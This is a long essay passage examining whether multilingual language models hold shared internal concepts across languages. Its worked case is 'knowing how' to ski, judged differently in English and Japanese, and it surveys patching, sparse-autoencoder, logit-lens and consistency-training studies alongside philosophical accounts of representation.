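In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied hidden states between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon".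 Between layers 12 and 16, it tended to write "limone", the Italian word for "lemon". From about layer 16 on, it wrote "libro", the Italian word for "book".

So in this task, the output language reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does, and a patch can change one without the other. This doesn't yet show that the concept is independent of language, because the model might represent "book" only as a German concept and be able to translate German concepts into other languages.

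To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged. They collected the hidden states for the word "book" from prompts with five different input languages, took the mean, and inserted it in place of the French word for "lemon". Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, hᵢ = c + lᵢ. The mean over k languages is then

(1/k) Σᵢ hᵢ = c + (1/k) Σᵢ lᵢ

and the concept part survives intact. If the concept were inseparable from each language, the mean would be a muddle. In fact the model wrote the Chinese for "book" with an even higher probability than when the patch came from a single pair of languages. The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. Given an averaged state and a prompt asking for definitions, Llama 2 could also write a good definition of the concept.

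This is good evidence that a model can use the same representation of a book in several languages. *When Meanings Meet* examines when such representations develop. The researchers patched 26 versions of EuroLLM-1.7B saved at different points in pretraining, using 256 pairs of nouns, and counted an answer as right only if the whole word was right. For most language pairs, patching in an averaged concept worked at least as well as asking for the translation, even in early versions. The gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smaller still for Russian, so some languages seem to connect to the shared representations better than others.

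Native speakers also checked the outputs and found that patching sometimes changed which sense of a word the model chose. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model sometimes translated it as "avocado", and with an averaged patch it wrote "attorney". The Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Some of the apparent improvement was therefore a change of sense. Averaging over many languages removes a sense that only one of them has. If "know how" has an ability sense in English that the Japanese phrase lacks, an averaged representation could lose that sense and still produce a perfect translation.

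### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole hidden state replaces everything in it at once. A sparse autoencoder splits the state into features first. It is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a hidden state h as a combination of a few items from a long list, then rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(TopK(Wₑh + bₑ)) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here f contains the strength of each feature. TopK keeps only the K largest values, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, and training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and can then check whether it is also active on translations of them. They can also change its strength and see what happens to the output.

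Lindsey and colleagues trained a related tool, a readable imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in their simplified diagrams for all three. The model therefore shared more features across the languages than it used in the same way.

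They then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small" in each language. Inserting features for "hot", also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. The model thus uses some of the same mechanisms in each language. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal to work, and the researchers set them to six times. The experiment therefore shows what the model can do under strong intervention, but is somewhat weaker evidence of what it normally does.

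Results from other models are more mixed. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems a model solved correctly in all six languages and trained sparse autoencoders that allow 128 active features per hidden state. They then measured what share of the active features two languages had in common on the same problem.

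| Model | Features shared between two languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 11–62% |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% |

Each range shows how the figure varied across a model's layers. All five models had solved these problems in every language, yet Llama shared almost no features between languages when it did so. Gemma's high figure is misleading, because about 90% of its features were shared regardless of which problem it was solving, and many of them may have had little to do with the problem.

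Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features are interchangeable. They took the features active in both languages and replaced their strengths in one language with those from the other. In Gemma, this changed the model's most probable next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. That is a high rate if the features do the same job in both languages, but the researchers swapped well over a hundred at a time. They also matched the two solutions by counting back from the end, so the swapped strengths may often have come from different steps of the reasoning.

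A second kind of autoencoder, trained to make the features of different languages more alike, increased CKA at nearly every layer. But in Gemma it also made the swaps more disruptive at all 16 layers tested, so making the features more similar did not make them more interchangeable. The features that the languages shared most consistently marked things like the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer, which are useful to share but far from a shared concept.

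### How English is the shared space?

There is evidence beyond the logit lens that the middle layers lean towards English, as Mizumoto and colleagues suspected. Schut and colleagues also steered models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states, such as the difference between the states for "love" and for "hate". Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even for text in another language. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's multilingual features often have stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, and describe English as the default output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found evidence, from both patching and the lens, of a default towards English, and towards the Latin alphabet more generally, in the middle layers. With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target language, the lens gave common English words a total probability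 of 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33.

Other results suggest that the leaning towards English is neither complete nor inevitable. *When Meanings Meet* compared patches taken from English alone with patches averaged over several other languages. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the English patches worked no better than the averaged ones and sometimes worse. The averaged patches may have benefited from reduced noise, but if the concept space were thoroughly English, the English patches should have worked better.

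The training text also affects which language appears in a model's middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) applied the logit lens to three models working in Japanese. Llama's middle layers showed English. Swallow, whose developers had trained it further on Japanese text, showed noticeable Japanese in those layers. In LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese, English was almost absent from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in blanks.

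A representation can lean towards English and still be shared. If a model uses the same state for a book in English and in Japanese, the two languages share that state, even if the nearest word to it is "book". A shared representation of knowing how would undermine the case that Mizumoto and colleagues imagine if it followed English usage in what it applies to. The model would then have no neutral standpoint between the two languages, and would have judged Tom by the English standard before writing its Japanese answer. We can't tell from the word that the lens displays whether any model is like this.

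### Situation, concept and verdict

"Shared representation" can refer to three things in Tom's case. The model may represent his situation the same way in both languages, as that of someone who has studied skiing but can't ski. It may also use the same concept of knowing how, which determines whether those facts are enough for him to know how to ski. And it may reach the same verdict on whether he does.

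A model can share some of these without the others. English and Japanese speakers seem to share only the situation, and the same could be true of a model. Its middle layers would then contain the same facts about Tom in both languages, and researchers could find high CKA and many shared features even though the model had no shared concept of knowing how. It would be unsurprising if such a model gave opposite answers in the two languages.

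A model could also reach the same verdict in both languages without using the same concept. Perhaps GPT-4o answered no in English because Tom can't ski, and no in Japanese because it had learned to be cautious about claims of skill. Or the model could represent the situation the same way in both languages, apply the same concept and reach the same verdict, but still write opposite answers because of what happens in its last layers. Only this last possibility fits the case Mizumoto and colleagues imagine.

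The experiments so far mostly don't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't use cases where the possibilities would lead to different results. *When Meanings Meet* and the study by Dumas and colleagues patched nouns such as "book" and "mill". Lindsey and colleagues traced opposites of simple adjectives. Bogdanov and Huang cite work by Brinkmann and colleagues that found shared features for grammatical concepts. Bogdanov and Huang's own study uses maths problems, which have the same answer in every language. Two other studies, by Ifergan and colleagues and by Ai and colleagues, tested facts about the world. This is closer to testing verdicts, but these questions also have only one right answer.

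For nouns like these, having the same concept is nearly the same as having the same translation, since an English speaker and a Japanese speaker would point to the same objects when asked for a book. This is not true of knowing how. If a patched hidden state made a model write the usual Japanese translation of "know how", that would show only that the state contained enough information to choose the words. A bilingual dictionary also contains that information, but it can't determine whether Tom knows how to do something.

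Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only very simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Knowing how might be harder to study than Waldeinsamkeit. A researcher can see at once that English has no single word for "Waldeinsamkeit", but "know how" has an ordinary Japanese counterpart, and the difference appears only when people apply the two phrases to someone like Tom or Ken.

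A better experiment would use a model whose internals researchers can inspect and that answers no in English but yes in Japanese when asked whether Tom knows how to ski. They could look for a pattern in its middle layers that separates people who clearly know how to ski, such as instructors, from people who clearly don't. Finding the same pattern in both languages wouldn't be enough to show a shared concept, because English and Japanese speakers agree about the clear cases. Instructors have learned to ski and can ski, so the pattern might track learning, ability or knowing how. Researchers would therefore need to check how the pattern classifies Tom and Ken. If it classified Tom as not knowing how to ski in both languages, the model would seem to have a common classification that its Japanese answer contradicts. If it classified him differently in each language, the model's processing would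 have diverged before that point, and there would be no common classification for the Japanese answer to contradict.

The researchers would then have to patch the state from the Japanese run into the English one and check whether the English answer changed from no to yes, since a pattern that the model doesn't use can't explain its answers. None of the studies described here does this for knowing how. A model could plausibly have a shared concept of knowing how, because models have shared representations of books and of smallness. Lindsey and colleagues also found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. But the surveys are a reason to expect less sharing for knowing how than for books.

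## How one internal state can lead to different answers

Suppose researchers found a model that represents Tom's situation the same way in English and Japanese, yet answers no in one language and yes in the other. The two runs would have to diverge somewhere between the shared state and the answer. Mizumoto and colleagues suggest that this happens in the final layer or the task head. A chatbot uses an output head, and the head's arithmetic makes it unlikely that the runs diverge there.

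### What the output head can do

All languages share one output head, so identical last states can't lead to different answers. The last state must therefore carry both the verdict and the language of the reply. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the choice of language depends on a small set of features in the final layers, which extract the language from the model's early layers.

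Separate task heads are an exception. A developer could train one head on the judgements of English speakers and another on those of Japanese speakers, and the two heads could give different labels to the same state. As far as anyone outside Microsoft knows, though, Copilot has no such pair of heads.

Could an output head still turn a shared verdict into opposite answers about Tom? The following argument is reasoning from how the head works, not an experimental finding. For two possible answers, softmax gives

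ln(p_yes / p_no) = (w_yes − w_no) · h / T

where w_yes and w_no are the rows of the matrix for the two tokens. Suppose a researcher asks for 1 instead of yes and 0 instead of no in both languages, so that the rows are the same. Suppose also that the last state is a sum, h = c + l, in which c depends only on the story and l only on the language. Switching from English to Japanese then adds the same amount to the right-hand side for every story. This could make the model readier to answer yes in Japanese generally, but it couldn't make a yes more likely for Tom and less likely for Ken. If a model did both, the story and the language must already have interacted in the layers before the head.

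With ordinary answers, the head uses the rows for "Yes" and "No" in English and those for "はい" and "いいえ" in Japanese. These rows could in principle respond to different parts of the story, but they also have to work for questions such as whether Paris is in France or whether seven is an even number. For the head to treat "はい" differently only when a question is about skill, some of the numbers in its rows would have to be set aside for that topic, and each row in Llama 3.2 1B has only 2,048. A difference confined to one concept therefore probably arises before the head.

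### A constructed example

An invented model with only two numbers in its shared state can illustrate this. Let i be 1 if a person has had instructions for an activity and 0 if not, and let a be 1 if he has the ability and 0 if not. Both numbers are the same whichever language the story is in. The score for "no" is always 0, the temperature is 1, and the score for "yes" is

English: s = 2a − 1

Japanese: s = 2i − 1

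The probability of a yes is then eˢ / (eˢ + 1).

| Person | i | a | Yes in English | Yes in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, who has studied skiing | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Ken, who can suddenly sing | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| An instructor | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A complete beginner | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The first two rows resemble the survey results only because the difference found in the surveys is built into the two formulas. Still, the example shows that one state can lead to opposite answers without any malfunction. It also shows that the state needn't contain a verdict, only the facts from which each language's rule produces one.

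Mizumoto and colleagues imagine a different case, in which a common representation favors one answer but the model gives the opposite answer in Japanese. Suppose the middle layers first reach a verdict by the English rule, v = 2a − 1, and pass on only v. The Japanese layers then can't produce the Japanese column of the table, because v = −1 for both Tom and the complete beginner. To tell the two apart, these layers also need i. With i, they could apply the Japanese rule to Tom directly. The model would then have a common verdict, but its Japanese answer wouldn't depend on it.

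### Ottawa and Toronto

A model's middle layers can favour one answer while its output gives another. When LLaMA2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it names Toronto. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens in *Lost in Multilinguality* and found the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, before the wrong Chinese name replaced it.

They built a test set called KLAR, with 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 types of question. They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in seven. English made up only 31.3% of BLOOM's training text, far less than in LLaMA2's. An answer counted as right only if the whole name was right, since a model can get the first token right and the rest wrong. For example, BLOOM uses the same first token for "Antarctica" and "South America" in Chinese, and it placed an Antarctic mountain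 in South America.

Wang and colleagues tracked the rank of the correct answer through the layers, in both the question's language and English. When LLaMA2 answered correctly, both versions rose from about layer 12 until layer 28 of 32, where the English version began to fall while the other kept rising. In BLOOM, both versions began to rise around layer 15 and separated at layer 19.

Comparing hidden states across languages identified the same layers. Up to about layer 12 in LLaMA2, questions in two different languages had nearly as similar states when one asked for the capital of Canada and the other for the capital of Spain as when both asked about Canada. This suggests that the model represents the kind of fact requested before it retrieves the fact itself. After that, states for the same fact stayed similar across languages until layer 28.

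To study errors, Wang and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. The correct answer rose in the middle layers as before, but a wrong one overtook it during the language transition. They conclude that the model often has the right answer but loses it in the last layers.

They then skipped those layers by using a linear formula, f(h) = Ah + b, to estimate the final hidden state from an earlier one. The output head turns this estimate into an answer. They fitted one formula per language, using 25 correctly answered facts for each type of question, and applied it from layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% in LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of facts gave lower accuracy than the formula, at 72.26% in LLaMA2 and 31.73% in BLOOM. Accuracy was lowest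 when the questions were translated into English and the answers translated back, at 53.88% and 28.03%.

The shortcut's success supports the diagnosis, since skipping layers shouldn't help if those layers work well. But the shortcut reduced the number of errors by only about a sixth in LLaMA2 and a seventh in BLOOM. It also starts two layers after the languages separate, so it replaces only the end of the transition. Some of the remaining errors may arise at layers 28 and 29, and others well before the transition.

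### How much goes wrong in the last layers

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how often the last step is to blame. They had Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, which makes 108 language pairs. If a correct word for the concept appeared at some intermediate layer, in any language except the source language, they counted the task as solved at that point. The share of failures due to translation is then

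(words right at some intermediate layer − words right at the end) / words wrong at the end

This share was over half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. The share reached 91.1% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi, a language it doesn't officially support.

The test for whether the model has solved the task is lenient, because one correct word at one layer in any of dozens of languages is enough. Results at the intermediate layers also depend somewhat on the output language. When Aya translated from Hindi, its success rate at those layers differed by 12 percentage points between English and Japanese as the target. So even here, how the model finds a concept before translating it is not completely independent of the output language.

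In both studies, the model had to find a particular word, such as the Chinese name for Ottawa or the Marathi for "cat". This can be hard, especially in a language that is rare in the training text. But "はい" is one of the most common words in Japanese, and a chatbot that can hold a conversation in Japanese can surely write it, so trouble finding the word is a poor explanation for a yes about Tom.

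Tests in which the answer is the same symbol in every language make a better comparison. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 multiple-choice questions to answer with a letter such as A or B. The models were still inconsistent across languages. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between the smallest Qwen model's rankings of the options in two languages averaged only 0.28.

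Lim and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare how probable each answer option was when worded in the question's language and in English. In the smaller Gemma models, English dominated the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's language had overtaken English by layer 22, well before the last layers. On a test of common sense in ten languages, the Qwen models answered less consistently in languages where English was less dominant (a correlation of about −0.9). The largest Qwen model did not show this relationship on the reading test, so larger models may be able to leave the shared space without losing consistency.

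Evidence from maths problems, whose answers are numerals, also suggests that the deficit arises in earlier layers. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of added weights, trained on English maths. The researchers retrained the early, middle or final layers separately on another language and checked which change repaired the model's performance in that language. The deficit was in the early and middle layers. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions that require combining facts from documents in different languages, and attributed most of the loss in performance to reasoning rather than to translating the final answer. Models replied in the wrong language more often when the question was in Arabic, Chinese or Russian, but this wasn't the main cause of the loss.

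The language of a question can also affect what a model recalls. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, asked models factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic exams, in the original language and in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean and 68% in English. Telling it to think in Korean raised its score on the English version only to 69%. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that switching languages while working on an answer lets models retrieve facts they can't retrieve in the original language.

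A yes-or-no question about Tom is more like these tests than like the question about Canada's capital, because the answer itself is easy to write. If a model gives opposite answers about him, the cause is more likely to be in the layers that retrieve how people use "know how" and apply this to the story than in the final layer.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers usually see disagreement between languages as a defect, and researchers have found several ways to reduce it. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had models translate 1,000 English maths questions into other languages and answer every version many times. Nobody told the models which answers were correct. They earned a higher reward for answers that were common across all the languages:

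R(y) = ln q(y), where q(y) = (1/L) Σₖ pₖ(y)

Here pₖ(y) is the fraction of a model's answers in language k that equal y, and L is the number of languages. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points, with the largest gain in the largest of three Qwen 2.5 models. Elhady and colleagues assume that equivalent problems have the same answer in every language, which is true of arithmetic.

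Suppose a developer applied this reward to Tom's story in ten languages, and the model nearly always answered yes in Japanese and no in the other nine. About a tenth of all its answers would be yes. A yes would receive a reward of ln 0.1 (about −2.3), and a no would receive ln 0.9 (about −0.1). Training would push the Japanese answer towards no, even if yes was correct in Japanese.

von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, rewarded correct answers to factual questions in 12 languages, with a bonus if the model got all 12 right. Rewarding correctness prevents the model from simply settling on a popular mistake. Their training raised OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on KLAR from 24.6% to 33.0% in languages used in training and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others. In one Spanish example, the untrained model's later layers favoured "London" but failed to produce "Londres". After training, "Londres"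 overtook the English form.

The same training increased the number of neurons mainly active on English text by 38%. This may mean the model relied more on English, though von Rad and colleagues call the evidence correlational. They also warn that better recall across languages can spread false or biased associations along with true ones.

Agreement between languages and access to knowledge can also improve separately. Von Rad and colleagues compared their training with a method from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) that brings a model's answer probabilities in different languages closer together. That method produced the largest gains in consistency on their multiple-choice test, but had almost no effect on Qwen 2.5 7B's results on KLAR, where the model has to come up with the answer itself.

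### Error or difference in meaning

*LinguaMap* (2026) distinguishes two ways a multilingual model can fail, by giving the wrong answer in the right language or the right answer in the wrong language. Copilot's "はい" about Tom was in the right language, so a test whose answer key has "no" for every language would count it as the first kind of failure, even if "yes" is right in Japanese.

Looking inside the model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the logit lens showed "No" in the middle layers of a Japanese run about Tom and "はい" overtaking it near the end. The curves would look like the ones for Ottawa and Toronto. We know Toronto is a mistake because we know the capital of Canada, which is the same in Chinese. To tell whether "はい" is a mistake, we need to know how Japanese speakers use their phrase for knowing how. If they apply it to people who have only studied, a shortcut past the last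 layers could make the model more consistent by turning a correct Japanese answer into an incorrect one.

Colour words raise the same difficulty because languages divide up colours differently. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare how models arrange colours in different languages. The average similarity between languages fell from 0.61 to 0.71 at the start, depending on the model, to 0.29 to 0.56 in the final layers. The paper attributes the decline partly to culturally specific naming and partly to differences in grammar and in how words are split into tokens, but the similarity scores alone can't separate these causes.

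A pattern across many questions is more informative than one answer. If a model has learned the Japanese meaning, it should answer yes about people who have studied skiing, swimming or juggling, and its Japanese and English answers should no longer differ when the question is whether those people can do the activity. Errors are more likely to be inconsistent, like Copilot's Japanese answers about the ski student and the swimming student. A consistent pattern wouldn't prove that the model has learned the Japanese meaning, because a model can also make the same mistake consistently, but it would be hard to dismiss as an error if it matched the judgements of Japanese speakers.

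### An experiment on skiing and karaoke

To test this properly, researchers could write four stories for each of about forty activities, in which a person has instructions, the ability, both or neither. English and Japanese speakers would judge the same stories, and bilingual translators would check the wording. With published weights, the researchers could read the probability of each answer instead of estimating it from a few trials. They should ask for 1 or 0 as well as for yes or no. If the answers for Tom and Ken still reversed between the languages with digits, it would be very hard to attribute the reversal to the output head.

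The logit lens could then show whether a Japanese run first favours "no" about Tom. To help locate the change, researchers could fit a version of the shortcut on ordinary yes-or-no questions in Japanese, such as whether Paris is in France, so that it learns to express a verdict in Japanese but learns nothing about knowing how. They would then apply it to Tom's story. If the answer changed from yes to no, the skipped layers probably treat knowing how in a special way. If it stayed yes, the difference probably arose before those layers. They could repeat the test from earlier and earlier layers until the answer changed, as long as the shortcut still worked on the ordinary questions.

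Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for its correct answers. They studied models that send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. For each factual question, they identified experts that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly than in languages where it failed. When they switched off about 20 of about 6,000 experts, the model stopped answering correctly in over 40% of cases.

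Researchers could use the same comparison to find experts that are more active when a model says yes about Tom. Switching those experts off should change the model's answer about Tom in Japanese without affecting its answers about instructors and complete beginners. Bandarkar and colleagues left out the first and last few layers, which they expected to handle language rather than knowledge, so a study of Tom would have to include them. It would also need repeated runs, because some apparent differences between languages are only variation between runs.

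No published study seems to have run this experiment on the Ski and Karaoke cases. Aya 23 could be a starting point, since its weights are public and it supports Japanese. The first step would be to check whether it gives opposite answers about Tom, since GPT-4o didn't.

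## The case for internal representation as meaning

Suppose the experiment found a model whose middle layers, in both languages, classify Tom as not knowing how to ski, although it answers "はい" in Japanese. If a model's meaning lies in its inner states, the classification seems to show what the model really means, and Mizumoto and colleagues are wrong to call internal representations "not so important".

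An example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this view attractive. They imagine someone who has beliefs and desires but speaks no French, and who pronounces French sentences phonetically. They leave open whether the sentences would mean anything when he says them. A French speaker could make the same sounds and mean something by them, so any difference in meaning seems to depend on what is inside the speaker.

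People can't inspect their own brain states, so philosophers study concepts by asking for judgements about cases. Mizumoto and colleagues study only models' answers because they think language models are in the same position. But anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this access to make questions about a model's mind easier to answer than they would be from behaviour alone. The numbers are unlabelled, so we also need an account of how a hidden state could be about skiing.

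### Conceptual role

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus test is one argument against meaning in language models. In this thought experiment, an octopus listens in on the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages about coconuts, but it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller conclude that text alone can't teach meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that reference, the link between a word and an object, does not determine meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. People also know what a postage stamp is, roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, without having thought of everything that could be one. A stamp might be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or be a chemical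 signal that intelligent ants put on their letters.

According to conceptual role theory, an internal state has its content because of its relations to other internal states. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn many of these relations from text because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They don't claim that models have captured human concepts perfectly. Researchers disagree even about the weaker claim that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. About half of language-processing researchers agreed with that claim in a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

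For English speakers, "knows how to ski" is closely connected with "can ski". The Japanese phrase seems to be more closely connected with "has learned how one should ski". If a model has learned these connections, its states for the two phrases play different roles and therefore have different contents, even if the vectors are almost identical. A single vector that leads the model to answer "no" about Tom in English and "yes" in Japanese would have a different role in each language. So finding the same vector in both runs wouldn't be enough to show that the model has one concept.

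It is hard to say how many of a state's relations matter to its meaning. If they all do, English and Japanese speakers don't share even the concept of a book, since books have slightly different associations for the two groups. If only the central ones matter, we have to decide whether the connection between knowing how and ability is central, which philosophers have debated since Ryle.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that models arrange words so similarly across languages that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. He takes this as evidence that models have more than relations between words, because their arrangement also matches independently obtained representations of other languages and of images. But the match is between whole arrangements, as with CKA, so it could miss the difference over Tom.

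### Information and causes

Smoke carries information about fire, and a hidden state might be about skiing in a similar way. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is the case if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of it is 1. Others require only that the state make it more probable. A common measure is mutual information:

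I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about a feature z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state R.

To apply this to knowing how, suppose a model's training text describes 100 people. Of these, 45 have studied skiing and can ski, 45 haven't studied it and can't ski, five are like Tom and five are like Ken. A state that is active exactly when a person can ski carries one bit of information about ability. It also carries about 0.53 bits about instruction, because ability and instruction match in 90 of the 100 cases. By the weaker standard, the state carries information about both, so information alone doesn't determine whether it stands for something closer to the English concept or the Japanese one.

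Dretske's standard rules out instruction here, because the probability is only 0.9. But a state that carries information in his sense can't be wrong, and representations sometimes are. Dretske therefore tied a state's content to the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so that the state can misrepresent things later. For a language model, the obvious learning period is training, which usually includes far more English than Japanese.

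A related objection is that a model trained only on text has no causal contact with skiers. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the causal chain can be indirect, since cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model. For knowing how, there are two such chains, one through English text and one through Japanese. If English writers use their phrase mainly for people who can ski, and Japanese writers use theirs for people who have learned how, an internal state shaped by both may have no single cause that could serve as its content.

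### Function acquired through training

A toad has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. On a teleosemantic account, this history gives the states the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, and they represent such things because they have that function.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, like evolution, can give a model's states functions, since it keeps settings that reduce prediction errors. They don't think it matters that training adjusts the weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random.

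If this is right, what a shared state represents depends on what made it useful. A verdict on Tom by the English standard would help a model predict English text but make its predictions of Japanese text worse. A record of what he has studied and what he can do would help with both, which gives some reason to expect a state shared by the two languages to represent the situation rather than the verdict. There is less reason to expect this in a model trained almost entirely on English, because an English verdict might be useful often enough for training to preserve it.

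If meaning depends on a model's training history, then, oddly, identical models could differ in meaning. Søgaard raises this objection against philosophers who think that only chatbots' words refer, because only chatbots have learned from human feedback. If a model was already so good that this extra training changed nothing, it would be the same before and after, but on this view its words would refer only afterward. Teleosemantics has a similar problem when two models reach the same weights through different training.

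Some people who locate meaning in the mind don't think language models have it. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy argue that facts about the mind and brain determine how words refer, and that people can communicate because their inner languages overlap enough. They think current models lack the cognitive systems that give many expressions their meaning. If they are right, even a perfectly shared hidden state wouldn't be a meaning of the human kind.

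### What makes a state a representation

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an inner state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour that relates to the feature and persists when circumstances change slightly. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

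Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. A driver can use it to get around the city, so it represents the streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the ink has nothing to do with what the driver does.

Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed that a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent it. Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation condition, partly because misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain failure. For example, a map that is right only about the highways works as well as a perfect one for a driver who stays on them.

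That is reasonable if the question is only whether a model has representations. But to decide whether Copilot's Japanese answer was wrong about Tom, we need to know what would count as getting him wrong. Harding's condition requires that a mistake be possible, but doesn't determine whether the English or the Japanese standard applies. This problem is close to Saul Kripke's sceptical argument that no fact about a speaker's dispositions determines what he ought to say.

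Work on the board game Othello shows how researchers can test whether a model's hidden states contain information and whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, separate classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input, to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%.

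The probe's success did not prove that the model represented the board. The model's hidden states might have contained only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. The researchers therefore changed the part of the hidden state that seemed to represent a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model used this information.

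### When a probe finds too much

A probe for knowing how could be even more misleading. In the constructed example from the last section, the shared state had one number for instruction and another for ability. A probe trained on English speakers' judgements would learn to use the ability number, and one trained on Japanese speakers' judgements would learn to use the instruction number. Given the same vector for Tom, the English probe would classify him as not knowing how to ski and the Japanese probe would classify him as knowing how. Each probe might agree perfectly with the judgements it was trained on, but the vector would not contain a judgement about whether Tom knows how to ski.

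Researchers usually keep probes small so that a probe can't do complicated work that the model doesn't do. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. But this precaution doesn't help here, because each probe needs only one number. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is not obvious what one can infer from a probe's success.

A probe can also learn a feature that only correlates with its target. Yetman describes a study by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes worked well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples.

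Changing the hidden state is a better test, but it needs its own check. Suppose researchers reverse the pattern that seems to mean "doesn't know how to ski", and the English answer about Tom becomes yes. They may have changed the model's verdict, or they may have made the model represent Tom as able to ski. Harding controls for this kind of problem by checking whether a probe for the other feature, here ability, still gives the same result after the change. An unchanged answer is also inconclusive, because another part of the model may be enough to produce it.

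### Block's machine

Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes thought no machine could use words appropriately across the endless variety of situations people can handle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that even a machine that could do this might have no intelligence.

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Because judges are easy to fool, he replaces their opinion with the stricter requirement that the machine be disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

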